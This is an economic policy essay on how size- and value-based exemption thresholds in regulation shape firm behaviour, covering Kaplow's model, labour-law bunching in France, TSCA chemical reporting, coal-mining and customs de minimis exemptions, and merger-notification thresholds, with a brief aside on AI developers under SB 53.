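Kaplow finds that a more expensive rule should not necessarily exempt more firms. One example is a firm with γ of about 0.185, which earns $163 whether it accepts regulation or clusters. If it clusters by cutting output from 43 units to 20, it saves $96.50 in compliance costs but loses the same amount of profit on the units it no longer makes, which leaves only the change in harm. The firm causes $43 of harm when regulated, at $1 per unit. Clustering raises this to $60 if each unregulated unit causes $3 of harm, but lowers it to $30 if each causes $1.50.

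Raising the exemption slightly affects society partly by leading boundary firms like this one to shrink and become exempt. It also lets firms already clustered at the threshold produce a little more, which can help or hurt society. If each extra unit does $3 of harm, the next unit from the firm with γ of 0.25 is still worth making, because it costs $5 to make and sells for $10. The next unit from the firm with γ of 0.45 is not worth making, because it adds only $1 of profit.

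Compliance costs enter both effects only indirectly, by determining which firm is on the boundary. If K were $30 instead of $10, the boundary firm would make 49 units when regulated, so more regulated harm would disappear when it shrank. That favors a higher exemption, but other changes can offset it, and Kaplow shows that the net result can favor either a higher or a lower one. When exempt output is harmful enough, the best exemption can be zero no matter how high compliance costs are, because a firm that can't afford to comply should close if the harm from each unit far exceeds its price.

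A threshold can do good even when no firm is above it. If complying is so expensive that every large firm shrinks to become exempt, total output and harm are still lower than they would be without the rule.

Kaplow shows what is possible but doesn't estimate what happens in any real industry. To apply his results, a regulator would need to know how harmful output is at exempt and regulated firms, and how many firms are near the threshold. The model also assumes that harm rises steadily with output, which is more realistic for smoke pollution than for explosions.

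### When the threshold is set on revenue

In the example, a threshold of 20 units is the same as a revenue threshold of $200, because every unit sells for $10. If prices can vary, a firm can stay below a revenue threshold by selling less or charging less. Suppose the firm with γ of 0.25 keeps making 32 units and cuts its price to $6.25. Its revenue of $200 makes it exempt, and its harm, at $3 per unit, rises from $32 to $96. The firm becomes exempt without the reduction in output that could make clustering harmless under a physical threshold.

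A manufacturer that depends on its sales for income wouldn't cut its price to $6.25, because it would earn $72, less than it would earn by complying. The price cut makes sense only for a firm with another source of money or another reason to want many users.

The extreme case is a product that its maker gives away, because sales revenue stays at zero however many people use it. If a million free copies each do $3 of harm, the total harm is $3 million. A revenue threshold can still cover a large company that gives one product away, because revenue from advertising and other products counts. But it does not cover a firm funded by investors rather than revenue, as the developer of an open-weight AI model might be. Giving away extra copies of a model also costs such a developer almost nothing, whereas a factory has to pay for every unit.

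### Bunching in practice

Kaplow's model predicts bunching, the clustering of firms just below a threshold. The best-known evidence comes from a headcount threshold in France, where many labor laws apply to firms with 50 or more employees. These firms must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and report detailed information on their staff.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms in an economy normally falls with size according to a power law. In France there is a bulge just below 50 employees and a shortage of firms just above. Among larger firms the pattern resumes, but with fewer firms of each size. American data show no such bulge. From the size of the bulge, the shortage and the drop, Garicano and colleagues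 estimated that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labor would.

They estimate the loss to the French economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Much of the larger figure comes from unemployment. Both figures leave out any benefit to workers, such as from the safety committees, because they model the duties only as a cost. They also find that most of this cost rises with each worker rather than being fixed. If so, the fixed-cost argument for an exemption is weak in this case.

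The bulge may also arise partly because some firms misreport their size. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in the policy brief *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, found that a significant share of companies deliberately declare fewer workers than they have. Whether a company met its duties on works councils and profit-sharing appeared to depend on its declared workforce, not its real one. They therefore advise caution about cost estimates that assume full compliance.

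Under-reporting reduces the economic cost of a threshold, because firms that lie about their size don't need to shrink, but it increases uncovered harm. In Kaplow's example, the firm with γ of 0.25 could make 40 units and report 20. At $3 of harm per unit, that would be $120, twice as much as if it had cut its output to 20.

California's cap-and-trade program, which makes large emitters hold permits for their greenhouse gases, sets its threshold in tons of emissions. *Threshold-based-exemption in environmental regulation and firms dynamics* found in data on polluting establishments that 40 percent of firms were exempt and that firms clustered around the threshold. New firms accounted for most of the clustering, which suggests that many of them choose a size below the threshold from the start. An agency that looked only for established firms that had shrunk would miss them. The paper then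 fitted an economic model to the California program and calculated that ending the exemption would raise output by 0.05 percent, which is far smaller than the French estimates. Bunching alone is therefore weak evidence of how much a threshold reduces output.

Firms may also grow toward a threshold when passing it brings a benefit. In *Energy Tax Exemptions and Industrial Production*, Gerster and Lamp (2024) studied German manufacturing plants that were exempt from a large electricity tax. The threshold was again physical, based on electricity use. Exempt plants used more electricity, and the increase was larger under a "notched" design, in which a plant that passes the threshold also gains on electricity it would have used anyway. Gerster and Lamp found no significant effect on production, exports or employment, so the plants appear to have used more electricity without producing more. Their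 simulations suggest that the distortion is large when a lot of money is at stake and qualifying is cheap.

There is less evidence on thresholds set in money, at least outside merger control, where companies sometimes size deals to avoid notification. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that tightened the rules on companies' financial reporting, has an exemption for small companies that depends on the market value of their publicly held shares. Kaplow cites Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman, who showed in 2009 that some firms stayed small to avoid the stricter requirements, though he doesn't say how large the effect was. He also cites a 2013 study by Anthony Holder and colleagues, which found that these firms' financial reports were of lower quality than those of firms just above the threshold.

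Firms can also split to stay below a threshold. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The “Small Business” Exemption Distortion* describes scrap-metal firms that divided in two as they approached a limit on annual sales, sometimes with a brother in charge of each half. The account is a recollection from an institute that campaigns against regulation, so it shows only that the tactic exists. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to a developer's own, so a company could not avoid the threshold by splitting into subsidiaries. It might still avoid it by splitting into two firms with separate owners.

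Firms will probably bunch less below a revenue threshold than at 49 employees. A manager can decide not to hire a fiftieth worker, but sales depend on customers, and turning them away is expensive. Suppose an AI developer makes a 20 percent profit on each additional dollar of sales and faces duties costing $2 million a year if its revenue exceeds $500 million. Staying below the threshold would pay only if the developer would otherwise have earned less than $510 million in revenue. A developer expecting $600 million would give up $20 million in profit to save $2 million. On these figures, few developers would hold back sales to avoid the duties, and most of those below the threshold would be there because they had too little revenue to reach it.

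## Exemptions that turn on the value of a product or shipment

A law can exempt firms or goods based on a firm's total sales, the share of its revenue from its main product, or the value of a single shipment. Total sales give a rough idea of what a firm can afford to spend on compliance. The main product's share of revenue indicates what business the firm is in. The value of a shipment determines how much duty a government loses by letting it in untaxed. American law has used all three to decide how closely the government watches chemical makers, coal pits and imported parcels, though none of them measures danger.

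### Chemical makers with low sales

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) lets the EPA require reports from companies that make or import chemicals, but generally exempts small manufacturers. The exemption mainly affects Chemical Data Reporting, a program in which sites report on their chemicals every four years. The agency uses the reports to decide which chemicals to assess for risk and to estimate people's exposure to them.

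The EPA's general definition of a small manufacturer dates from 1988 and has two sales thresholds. EPA's *Small Manufacturer Definition Update for Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (2020) tripled both to account for inflation:

| What the manufacturer need not report | Annual sales before the change | Annual sales since the change |
|---|---|---|
| Any chemical, in any quantity | Below $4 million | Below $12 million |
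| Chemicals it makes or imports in quantities up to 100,000 pounds a year at a site | Below $40 million | Below $120 million |

A parent company's sales count toward the $120 million, as the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor notes.

Suppose a company with $50 million in sales makes 150,000 pounds of a solvent and 20,000 pounds of a dye at one site. It must report the solvent but not the dye. A company with $11 million in sales does not have to report either chemical. If that smaller company sells a single chemical at $1 a pound, it can make 11 million pounds a year without reporting, which is 110 times the 100,000 pounds at which the larger company must start reporting.

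The EPA kept the 100,000-pound limit because large-scale production creates more potential for exposure and release. If a company makes a chemical in substantial quantities, the agency wrote, "it is inappropriate to exempt that company." That is a good reason for the limit, but it is also a reason against the exemption below $12 million, which has no such limit. The lower threshold has to be justified by cost. Small manufacturers have fewer administrative staff and find it harder to compile the data, so the fixed-cost argument is strongest for them.

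To estimate the effect of the new thresholds, the EPA applied them to the reports it had received in 2016. It expected 127 sites to stop reporting altogether and another 173 to drop at least one chemical from their reports. The agency would lose 1,248 reports, or 3 percent of the total, but only 0.09 percent of the reported volume. Industry would save about $7 million over four years, or roughly $5,600 for each lost report.

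The loss is tiny by weight, but by that measure a pound of a mild chemical counts the same as a pound of a very toxic one. A better check is to look at the chemicals on the TSCA Work Plan, which the EPA has picked out for further assessment. The agency estimated that it would lose about 3 percent of reports on those chemicals, the same as for chemicals in general, so the change doesn't seem to have reduced reporting on them disproportionately. These figures measure only the effect of raising the thresholds, so they leave out companies that were exempt before 2020 and had sent no reports.

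Four commenters wanted the EPA to define small manufacturers by number of employees, using the Small Business Administration's limits for each industry. Under that definition alone, the agency would have lost about 20 percent of all reports and 23 percent of those on Work Plan chemicals. The definition would also have been hard to enforce, and harder to check than total sales, because companies decide for themselves whether they are exempt and many sites fit several industry codes with different limits. If a company chose the wrong code and sent no report, the EPA might not know that it made chemicals at all.

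Another commenter asked the EPA to define "total sales" for fossil-fuel power generators as only their sales of electricity from coal-fired plants. The EPA refused because the exemption is for companies with limited money and staff, and a fraction of a company's revenue doesn't show whether it is one of them.

The EPA adjusted the dollar thresholds for inflation but saw no reason to change the weight limit, since a pound of a chemical was the same quantity in 2020 as in 1988. Scrap-metal recyclers complained that the higher sales thresholds would do little for them because their dense materials soon reach the 100,000-pound limit. The agency decided that separate limits for each industry or chemical would take too much work to set and update, so it kept a single weight limit for thousands of substances, regardless of their toxicity.

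### Coal dug along with other minerals

The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires coal operators to obtain a permit, post a bond and meet environmental standards. It also charges them a fee, originally 35 cents per ton of surface-mined coal, to repair abandoned mines. The Act exempts coal extraction that is "incidental to the extraction of other minerals" if coal makes up no more than 16⅔ percent of the tonnage removed for commercial use or sale.

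The exemption originated with a proposal from the Carbon Limestone Company, according to the Office of Surface Mining's *Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* (1989), the rule that implements it. The company had a quarry 117 feet deep with a 24-inch coal seam above the limestone, and in 1973 it proposed exempting pits where coal was no more than 15 percent of saleable output. Congress set the limit at one-sixth. According to a Senate report, the exemption was meant for businesses like limestone quarries, which come across coal while digging for something else.

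A limit on tonnage alone is easy to get around if an operator can count soil and rock as "other minerals." Galloway and Fitzgerald (1985), in *Abuse of the Surface Mining Act*, wrote that almost any mountaintop or hillside mine in Appalachia could be engineered to remove six times as much of this material as coal. Both were lawyers who wanted stricter enforcement. The 1989 rule stopped operators from counting topsoil, waste and fill, and it added two tests to decide whether coal was really incidental:

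- The coal must lie above, or immediately below, the deepest layer of the other mineral that the operator extracts.
- The coal must bring in no more than 50 percent of the revenue from the coal and other minerals in the same pit.

A pit is exempt from the Act only if it passes all of these tests and the tonnage test.

The agency adopted the revenue test because it considered revenue the best evidence of what a business is for. Tonnage is poor evidence because a ton of coal is usually worth more than a ton of the rock around it. A state regulator that opposed the revenue test supplied figures, based on 1986 production and sales, for how much of each mineral an operator would have to sell to match the revenue from one ton of coal. These figures also give coal's share of revenue at a pit that is exactly at the tonnage limit, with five tons of the other mineral for each ton of coal:

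| Other mineral | Tons needed to match revenue from one ton of coal | Coal's share of revenue at the tonnage limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shale | 21.3 | 81% |
| Limestone | 7.8 | 61% |
| Clay | 5.1 | Just over 50% |

If the tonnage test were the only one, a shale pit could get four-fifths of its revenue from coal and still be exempt from the Act. Without the tonnage test, an operator could dig ten tons of coal for each ton of a mineral that sold for ten times as much per ton, and still be exempt because half of its revenue came from the mineral. The tonnage test allows only a fifth of a ton of coal for each ton of the mineral.

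Commenters also worried that operators would dump limestone on the market below cost to justify digging coal. The revenue test discourages this because a lower limestone price raises coal's share of revenue, which brings the operator closer to regulation. Under a threshold on total revenue, a lower price would instead help a firm stay below the limit. If an operator uses the coal itself, the coal counts at its market value, and sales to related companies must have a legitimate business purpose. Each pit also has to qualify separately, so an operator can't offset a coal pit against a limestone quarry several miles away. A federal appeals court had taken the same view of the reclamation fee after operators tried to combine their sites, according to ELR's *United States v. Beaird Coal Co* (1987).

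The revenue test also has drawbacks. The state regulator said it lacked the staff to check revenue and market values, and warned that a change in prices could end an exemption even if the mining stayed the same. By its figures, a quarry that sells nine tons of limestone for each ton of coal gets 46 percent of its revenue from coal. If the price of limestone falls by 20 percent, coal's share rises to 52 percent. The agency replied that the 50 percent limit left enough room for price changes. The agency also counts all revenue since mining began instead of one year's revenue, which reduces the effect of a bad year.

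There is fairly little evidence that operators misused this exemption. When Galloway and Fitzgerald interviewed state officials in late 1984, several states reported no problems, and Illinois had approved only one exempt operation. Ohio, where forty to fifty operators claimed the exemption, had found some problems with the percentages and dealt with them through audits. Galloway and Fitzgerald described the exemption mainly as an invitation to future abuse. By 1989 the agency said it needed the rule "to halt and prevent abuse." The state regulator predicted that several exempt operations would fail the revenue test, which suggests that some pits were already earning most of their money from coal. The tests remain in eCFR's *Exemption for Coal Extraction Incidental to the Extraction of Other Minerals*.

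Operators abused another exemption in the same Act much more, although its threshold was physical. It covered mines that affected two acres or less, and operators claimed it for about 3,000 mines. Galloway and Fitzgerald estimated from agency files and interviews with federal inspectors that at least 75 percent of the claims were improper. Titan Coal Corporation mined eight sites of under two acres each in Virginia in about ten months. Other companies deeded their haul roads to county governments, because public roads didn't count toward the two acres, and some kept locked gates across the roads afterward.

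The 75 percent estimate comes from critics of the exemption, but the agency's inspection records describe the same tactics. The comparison suggests that how well a threshold resists abuse depends less on whether it uses money or a physical quantity than on how cheaply a firm can change the number. It cost a coal company almost nothing to draw a boundary around each small pit, while finding real customers for five tons of limestone per ton of coal was much harder.

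### Parcels worth up to $800

Since 1938, American customs law has allowed officials to waive duty on low-value goods to avoid "expense and inconvenience to the Government disproportionate to the amount of revenue" at stake. The threshold for this waiver, known as the de minimis exemption, was originally $1. Congress raised it to $5 in 1978, $200 in 1993 and $800 in 2016. The threshold applied to the total value of the goods that one person imported on one day.

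Value is a sensible measure for deciding when duty is worth collecting, because duty is usually a percentage of the price. If a $30 parcel would owe 10 percent and cost $5 to process, the government would lose $2 by collecting. An $800 threshold is hard to justify this way, because the government would give up $80 in duty on an $800 parcel to avoid the same $5 cost. A threshold that high mainly makes imports cheaper and faster. *Imports and the Section 321 (De Minimis) Exemption* (Casey 2025), a history for the Congressional Research Service, links changes in the exemption to shifts in trade policy and economic priorities.

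Exempt parcels rose from 139 million in 2015 to more than 1.36 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Merchandise* (2026). The agency attributes the growth to online shopping, the higher threshold and a voluntary electronic entry process it introduced in 2019, and says the growth accelerated during the pandemic. The higher threshold was probably not the main cause, because many of the parcels would have qualified under the old $200 threshold. The trade outlet Supply Chain Dive put the total value of exempt goods at $64.6 billion in 2024, or just under $50 per parcel.

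A threshold on each shipment doesn't limit the total value a seller can import duty-free. A retailer that imports 1,000 dresses worth $20 each in one container owes duty on a $20,000 shipment. If it instead mails each dress from abroad to a different customer, every parcel is exempt. The one-person, one-day rule doesn't prevent this because each customer counts as a separate importer. CBS News reported that retailers such as Shein and Temu used the exemption to sell very cheap clothing and other goods to Americans. According to the White House, most of the exempt parcels came from China and Hong Kong.

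The exemption from duty and tax also reduced the information that inspectors received about parcels below the value threshold. Carriers could clear most of these parcels with only a shipping document or a list of such documents, which often failed to identify the sender, the recipient or even the contents. Low-value parcels can still be dangerous, since a small packet of fentanyl or a faulty electrical appliance can easily have a declared value below $800.

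U.S. Customs and Border Protection says that people used the exemption to try to bring in fentanyl and other drugs, firearms and counterfeits, and that shoppers who don't know the import rules may buy products that fail American safety standards. It also cites an "apparent perception" among criminal organizations that inspectors are less likely to stop low-value parcels. This plausibly explains why smugglers would choose such parcels, but it doesn't establish that the parcels carried more contraband per pound than other freight, or that ending the exemption would keep much contraband out.

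In January 2025 the agency had proposed a narrower remedy, which would have kept the exemption but required more data about each parcel. It later rejected this because the extra data would bring in no duty and would add to the cost of handling parcels. It also argued that duty would discourage people from sending unlawful goods through ordinary commerce, though a few dollars seems unlikely to deter someone mailing fentanyl. Revenue is a legitimate reason to end the exemption, but the safety argument mostly supports requiring better data, which the government could do for a parcel of any value.

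The original defense of the exemption was that duty on small parcels costs more to collect than it brings in. That argument is weaker now than it was in 1938. The agency says electronic filing has made its own cost of collecting duty negligible. Supply Chain Dive reported that by mid-December 2025 the agency had collected more than $1 billion that year on more than 246 million low-value shipments. That is about $4 per shipment, which may well exceed what the government spends on each one. But this comparison leaves out what carriers and sellers spend on the paperwork, some of which they pass on to buyers.

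Consumers also lose the low prices that the exemption made possible. CBS News reported that for the first six months after the exemption ended, postal shippers could choose to pay a flat charge of $80 to $200 per package, depending on where the goods came from. Even the $80 charge was more than the average exempt parcel had been worth in 2024. For a buyer of harmless clothing, that is a large cost with no gain in safety.

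President Trump ended the exemption for China and Hong Kong in May 2025. An executive order of July 30 then suspended it for all countries, effective August 29, and U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2025) issued a notice to carry out the order. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs. The Court did not address the suspension, and the president continued it the same day.

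In June 2026 U.S. Customs and Border Protection used its own powers under the Tariff Act to give the suspension a separate legal basis. One interim rule covers goods that arrive by any route except the mail, and *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Mail Shipments* (2026) covers the mail. Congress had already voted in July 2025 to end the exemption permanently from July 1, 2027, and the June rules suspend it in the meantime. Separate exemptions for gifts and for travelers' belongings remain. Other trading partners have also tried since 2025 to limit online imports from China or restrict their preferential treatment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China’s E-Commerce Exports and U.S. De Minimis Policies*.

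### A valuable product with a dangerous by-product

Value tests work worst when a firm's main product is valuable and its by-product is cheap but dangerous. Suppose a plant sells $200 million of pigment a year and also produces 50,000 pounds of a toxic by-product, which it sells for $5,000. An exemption for low-value products would cover the by-product. A test based on the main product would exempt it too, because almost all of the plant's revenue comes from pigment. The by-product's price reflects what buyers will pay for it and doesn't include the harm it may do to the plant's neighbors.

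TSCA's sales thresholds work better in this case because the plant's total sales are too high for it to count as a small manufacturer, and TSCA reporting covers by-products as well as main products. SB 53 also uses total revenue, so a large company can't avoid the threshold by arguing that AI is a minor part of its business.

But suppose a company with $10 million in sales runs a similar process and also produces 50,000 pounds. It is also exempt under TSCA's lower threshold. A physical threshold of, say, 10,000 pounds of the by-product would apply to both companies.

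The coal rule contains a reasonable argument for exempting some by-products. A limestone quarry would dig through the coal seam whether or not it could sell the coal, so the damage to the land would be much the same. One commenter told the Office of Surface Mining that operators who needed a coal permit might throw the coal away. Requiring a permit would then waste the coal without protecting any land.

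This argument works only when the main activity would cause the harm anyway. It doesn't apply to the pigment plant, whose toxic by-product adds a separate danger that the plant might be able to contain. The fixed-cost argument for exemption is also weak, since a plant with $200 million in sales can probably afford the controls.

Another weakness of tests based on shares is that they allow more of the by-product as the main business grows. At the 1986 prices, a quarry that sold 7.8 million tons of limestone could also sell a million tons of coal and pass both the tonnage and revenue tests, while a mine that produced only coal would have to comply with the Act at 50,000 tons.

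As a partial remedy, TSCA removes a small manufacturer's exemption for a chemical once the EPA has proposed or issued certain rules or orders about it. This could bring the $10 million company into the reporting program, but only after the EPA had identified the by-product as a concern. If only small manufacturers make a chemical, the agency may receive no routine reports that would prompt it to investigate.

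## Merger review thresholds based on price and turnover

Like the sales thresholds for chemical reports, a merger threshold decides who has to report to the government. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main American merger law, bans any merger that may substantially lessen competition, whatever its size. But companies have to notify the authorities before completing a merger only if it is large enough. The authorities can still challenge a smaller merger, but they have to find out about it themselves. Congress raised the American threshold sharply in 2001, and economists' comparisons of mergers before and after the change are the best causal evidence on what a value threshold does.

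### Premerger notification

Until 1976, American officials learned of most mergers from the press. Companies bought competitors quietly and had already combined the businesses by the time the government noticed. Barrios and Wollmann (2022), in *A New Era of Midnight Mergers*, compare undoing such a deal to unscrambling eggs. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, cites El Paso Natural Gas, which bought its only potential rival in one market. The government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

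The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires both companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice and then wait, usually for 30 days. The agencies can extend the wait by asking for more documents. If they object to the merger, they usually negotiate a divestiture, in which the companies sell some of the businesses that compete with each other. The agencies can also sue after the waiting period, even if they did nothing during it.

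Accounts of the 2001 change disagree about the old threshold. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) puts it at $10 million, and Stapp puts it at $15 million. Both figures come from the old statute, which the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 18a* (2011) reproduce. A merger had to pass two tests before the companies needed to report it:

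- One company had at least $100 million in annual sales or assets, and the other had at least $10 million. (For some targets outside manufacturing, only assets counted.)
- The buyer would hold at least 15 percent of the target's voting shares or assets, or more than $15 million worth of them.

Anyone who buys a whole company holds more than 15 percent of it, so under the statute's wording, whether the companies had to report a full takeover depended on the size of the target. The threshold was $10 million.

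Since February 2, 2001, companies have had to report a merger only if the buyer would hold more than $50 million of the target's shares and assets. The test of company size still applies to deals of up to $200 million, but companies must report larger deals however small the target is. All these figures have risen with national output since 2005, and the $50 million threshold is now $134 million.

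### The 2001 increase

Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, studied American mergers from 1994 to 2011. He compared "newly exempt" mergers, which companies had to report only before the change, with "never exempt" mergers, which were large enough to report throughout. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) gives the yearly averages, leaving out 2001 itself:

| | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
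|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Notifications | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 |
| Never exempt mergers | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Notifications | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations | 286 | 250 |

The agencies opened about 7.5 investigations for every 100 newly exempt mergers before the change and fewer than one afterward. The rate for never-exempt mergers hardly changed, rising from 19 per 100 to 20. The count for newly exempt mergers is partly an estimate, because Wollmann had only the Justice Department's number of cases outside the notification program and doubled it to allow for the FTC. But an error in that estimate could not explain a fall of more than 90 percent.

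The agencies could still challenge the newly exempt mergers, so the fall shows how much they had relied on notification to find cases. It doesn't show whether companies changed their behavior, so Wollmann looked at horizontal mergers, in which both companies are in the same industry and may compete with each other. If fear of review had been holding companies back, horizontal mergers should have become more common relative to other mergers after 2001, but only among newly exempt mergers.

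Wollmann's estimate is therefore a difference between two differences. In one version, which excludes deals over $150 million, newly exempt horizontal mergers rose by 293 a year relative to other newly exempt mergers. Among never-exempt mergers, the same comparison gives a rise of 58. He subtracts the 58 because whatever caused it probably affected smaller companies too, which leaves 235 extra horizontal mergers a year. Including the larger deals raises the estimate to 324, or about a fifth of all newly exempt mergers in those years. Excluding software companies, which made many of these deals, gives 241. The total number of mergers fell, so these are increases over what would otherwise have happened.

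The study could classify only mergers with a published price, and about 60 percent have none. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann examined the deals he had left out. Horizontal mergers also became more common among these deals after 2001, by an even larger margin. Deals without a published price also rose by nearly 50 percent relative to deals with one. This suggests that some companies kept quiet to avoid attention, as lawyers had advised. One guide for practitioners warned that even a press release could alert the agencies to a deal.

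Barrios and Wollmann tested this explanation with a securities rule that requires a listed company to promptly announce any acquisition worth 10 percent or more of its own assets. Among mergers exempt from notification, the share of horizontal mergers falls by 11 percent at the 10 percent mark, apparently because companies avoid buying competitors when they would have to disclose it. The share doesn't fall among mergers that the agencies already know about. A notification threshold can therefore also reduce what investors and the public learn about exempt deals.

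### Whether the extra mergers do harm

More mergers between companies in the same industry don't by themselves prove that consumers are worse off. Stapp accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but makes three objections to calling the result harmful:

- The study counts two companies as competitors if they share a four-digit industry code, and these codes are usually much broader than real markets. Two funeral homes a thousand miles apart have the same code.
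- The data can't separate mergers that reduce competition from mergers that make companies more efficient. Some companies may have bought small competitors because they no longer risked a mistaken challenge.
- The agencies blocked so few mergers, 13 a year before the change and 9 after, that the figures can't show whether the mergers they missed were ones they would have stopped.

Wollmann said that his results did not settle where the threshold should be, because he had not measured the harm or the savings. His later study of kidney dialysis, which he summarizes in *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers much of this for that industry.

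Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week, so they use clinics near home. Medicare sets most prices, so clinics compete for patients mainly on quality. The industry is worth $100 billion, but a local market may have just two clinics, each worth $3 million to $5 million. If one buys the other, patients have no alternative, and the purchase price is far too low for the companies to have to notify antitrust authorities.

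Between 1996 and 2017, about 4,000 clinics changed owners, and companies had to report only around half of these changes. Wollmann calculated how much each purchase would concentrate its local market, using a standard index:

Predicted increase in concentration = 2 × buyer's market share × target's market share

With market shares in percent, a merger between two of ten equally sized clinics adds 200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a merger between two of three adds about 2,200, and a merger between the only two adds 5,000. When companies had to report the deal, the FTC almost never acted on small increases, but it forced divestitures in nearly 90 percent of the purchases that increased concentration most. For exempt deals, the rate stayed close to zero even when the purchase created a monopoly. Other things equal, exemption reduced the likelihood of enforcement by about 90 percent.

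Patients did worse after the exempt purchases that most increased market concentration. Their survival rate fell by 2 percentage points, from 86 percent, so the share who died rose by about a seventh. The share who went to the hospital rose by 4 points, from 64 percent. Both rates are adjusted for how ill the patients were and had been stable before the purchases. In a separate study of mergers between national dialysis chains, which are large enough to report, David Cutler, Leemore Dafny and Christopher Ody found no link between concentration and quality. One would expect this result if the FTC had already stopped the harmful mergers.

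Wollmann then used an economic model to estimate what would have happened if companies had reported every dialysis merger and the FTC had treated small deals as it treated large ones. The gain in patients' lives would have been worth about $2.1 billion, and the agency would have spent an extra $10 million. The agency's cost is low partly because companies would not have attempted most of the harmful mergers. These figures leave out companies' compliance costs, but only about 2,000 of the clinic purchases were exempt, so those costs would have to reach roughly $1 million per exempt clinic to cancel the gain.

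The dialysis study uses local markets instead of industry codes, measures harm to patients directly, and shows that the FTC stopped similar mergers when it knew about them. Stapp's objections therefore have little force in dialysis. They still apply to the 324 extra mergers a year across the economy, because nobody has measured the effect of most of them. Small mergers are also likely to do unusual damage in dialysis, since patients can't travel far and clinics can't compete on price. Wollmann expects the benefits of notification to exceed the costs in many other industries too. That is plausible for hospitals, veterinary clinics and funeral homes, which also serve local customers, but less clear for companies that sell nationwide.

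### Deals priced to stay below the threshold

Companies can also change the price of a deal to avoid notification, which is a form of bunching. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) examined American mergers from 2001 to 2019 and found about 40 percent more deals than expected just below the threshold. It found no such excess in hotels and real estate, where mergers are exempt at any price. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart add that the cluster moves each year with the threshold, so a preference for round numbers is unlikely to explain it.

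Sellers normally resist a lower price, so the buyer has to offer something else. Suppose two companies agree that a target is worth $140 million when the threshold is $134 million. They could set the price at $130 million and give the target's chief executive a good job after the merger. They could also use an earnout, a later payment that depends on the target's results and leaves room for judgment in valuing the deal. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found that both arrangements were more common in deals just below the threshold, as were cash payments and more generous insurance for the target's directors. The target's owners may lose from this even if its managers gain.

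The deals bunched just below the threshold were more often between competitors, especially in the same state or in concentrated industries. After such deals, profit margins in the industry rose by 1.1 percentage points more than after similar deals just above the threshold. The evidence on consumer prices is much thinner because it comes from only three acquisitions. Prices rose after the one just below the threshold and did not change after the other two.

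American law forbids companies from manipulating a deal's value to avoid notification, which may deter many of them. Wollmann found no bunching of dialysis mergers just below the threshold and attributed this to legal risk. Deal prices near a round number are also hard to interpret because prices cluster there. In his economy-wide data, 293 deals were priced at exactly $50 million, compared with 200 at $45 million and 142 at $55 million.

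Bunching probably accounts for only a small part of what the agencies miss. A single dialysis clinic, for example, costs so much less than the threshold that the deal avoids review without anyone adjusting the price. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart estimate that reviewing the bunched deals would have increased the number of in-depth investigations by 4 to 6 percent.

Aggarwal and Baxamusa, in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, looked for harm without manipulation. They studied targets listed on the stock market, whose value is public and therefore hard to disguise, and found no bunching. They compared 483 mergers up to $50 million below the threshold with 469 up to $50 million above it. After the exempt mergers, relative to the others:

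- Research spending by the combined company was 14 percent lower.
- The number of patents, relative to the company's assets, was 34 percent lower.
- Capital spending was 8 percent lower.
- The buyer was 21 percentage points more likely to close the target's sites within three years.

A narrower comparison of 201 deals within $10 million of the threshold gave similar results for research, patents and investment. After exempt mergers, competitors' profits rose while their own research spending fell. This fits weaker competition better than the possibility that the mergers eliminated wasteful spending, because more efficient buyers should have hurt their competitors. The estimated 22 percent fall in competitors' research spending is surprisingly large for the purchase of a company worth less than $100 million, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Aggarwal and Baxamusa also say they can't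 tell whether the lost research would have been worth its cost.

In the drug industry, a company with a profitable drug may buy a firm that is developing a competing one to stop the target's research. The target may have no sales, because it can't sell a drug that is still in trials. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma found in 2021 that established drug companies bought some innovative firms solely to end their projects, and that some of these deals were just below the notification threshold, as Kepler, Naiker and Stewart report.

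### Firms that matter before they earn money

Many countries decide which mergers to review by the companies' turnover, the usual European term for revenue. Turnover measures current sales, so it is a poor measure of a company whose importance lies in an unfinished product or in users it does not yet charge. If a large company buys such a company at that stage, the merger may eliminate a future competitor without adding much to the buyer's current sales.

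Thresholds based on book assets have a similar weakness, because accounting standards don't let companies record most of the knowledge, software and research they develop themselves. A drug developer that has spent ten years on a promising compound may therefore have little on its balance sheet except cash and laboratory equipment. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024), in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, find that this omission lets hundreds of acquisitions a year go unreported in the United States, mostly in pharmaceuticals and technology. Kepler and colleagues report in a later draft that the buyers in these deals went on to charge higher markups, especially when their products overlapped with the target's.

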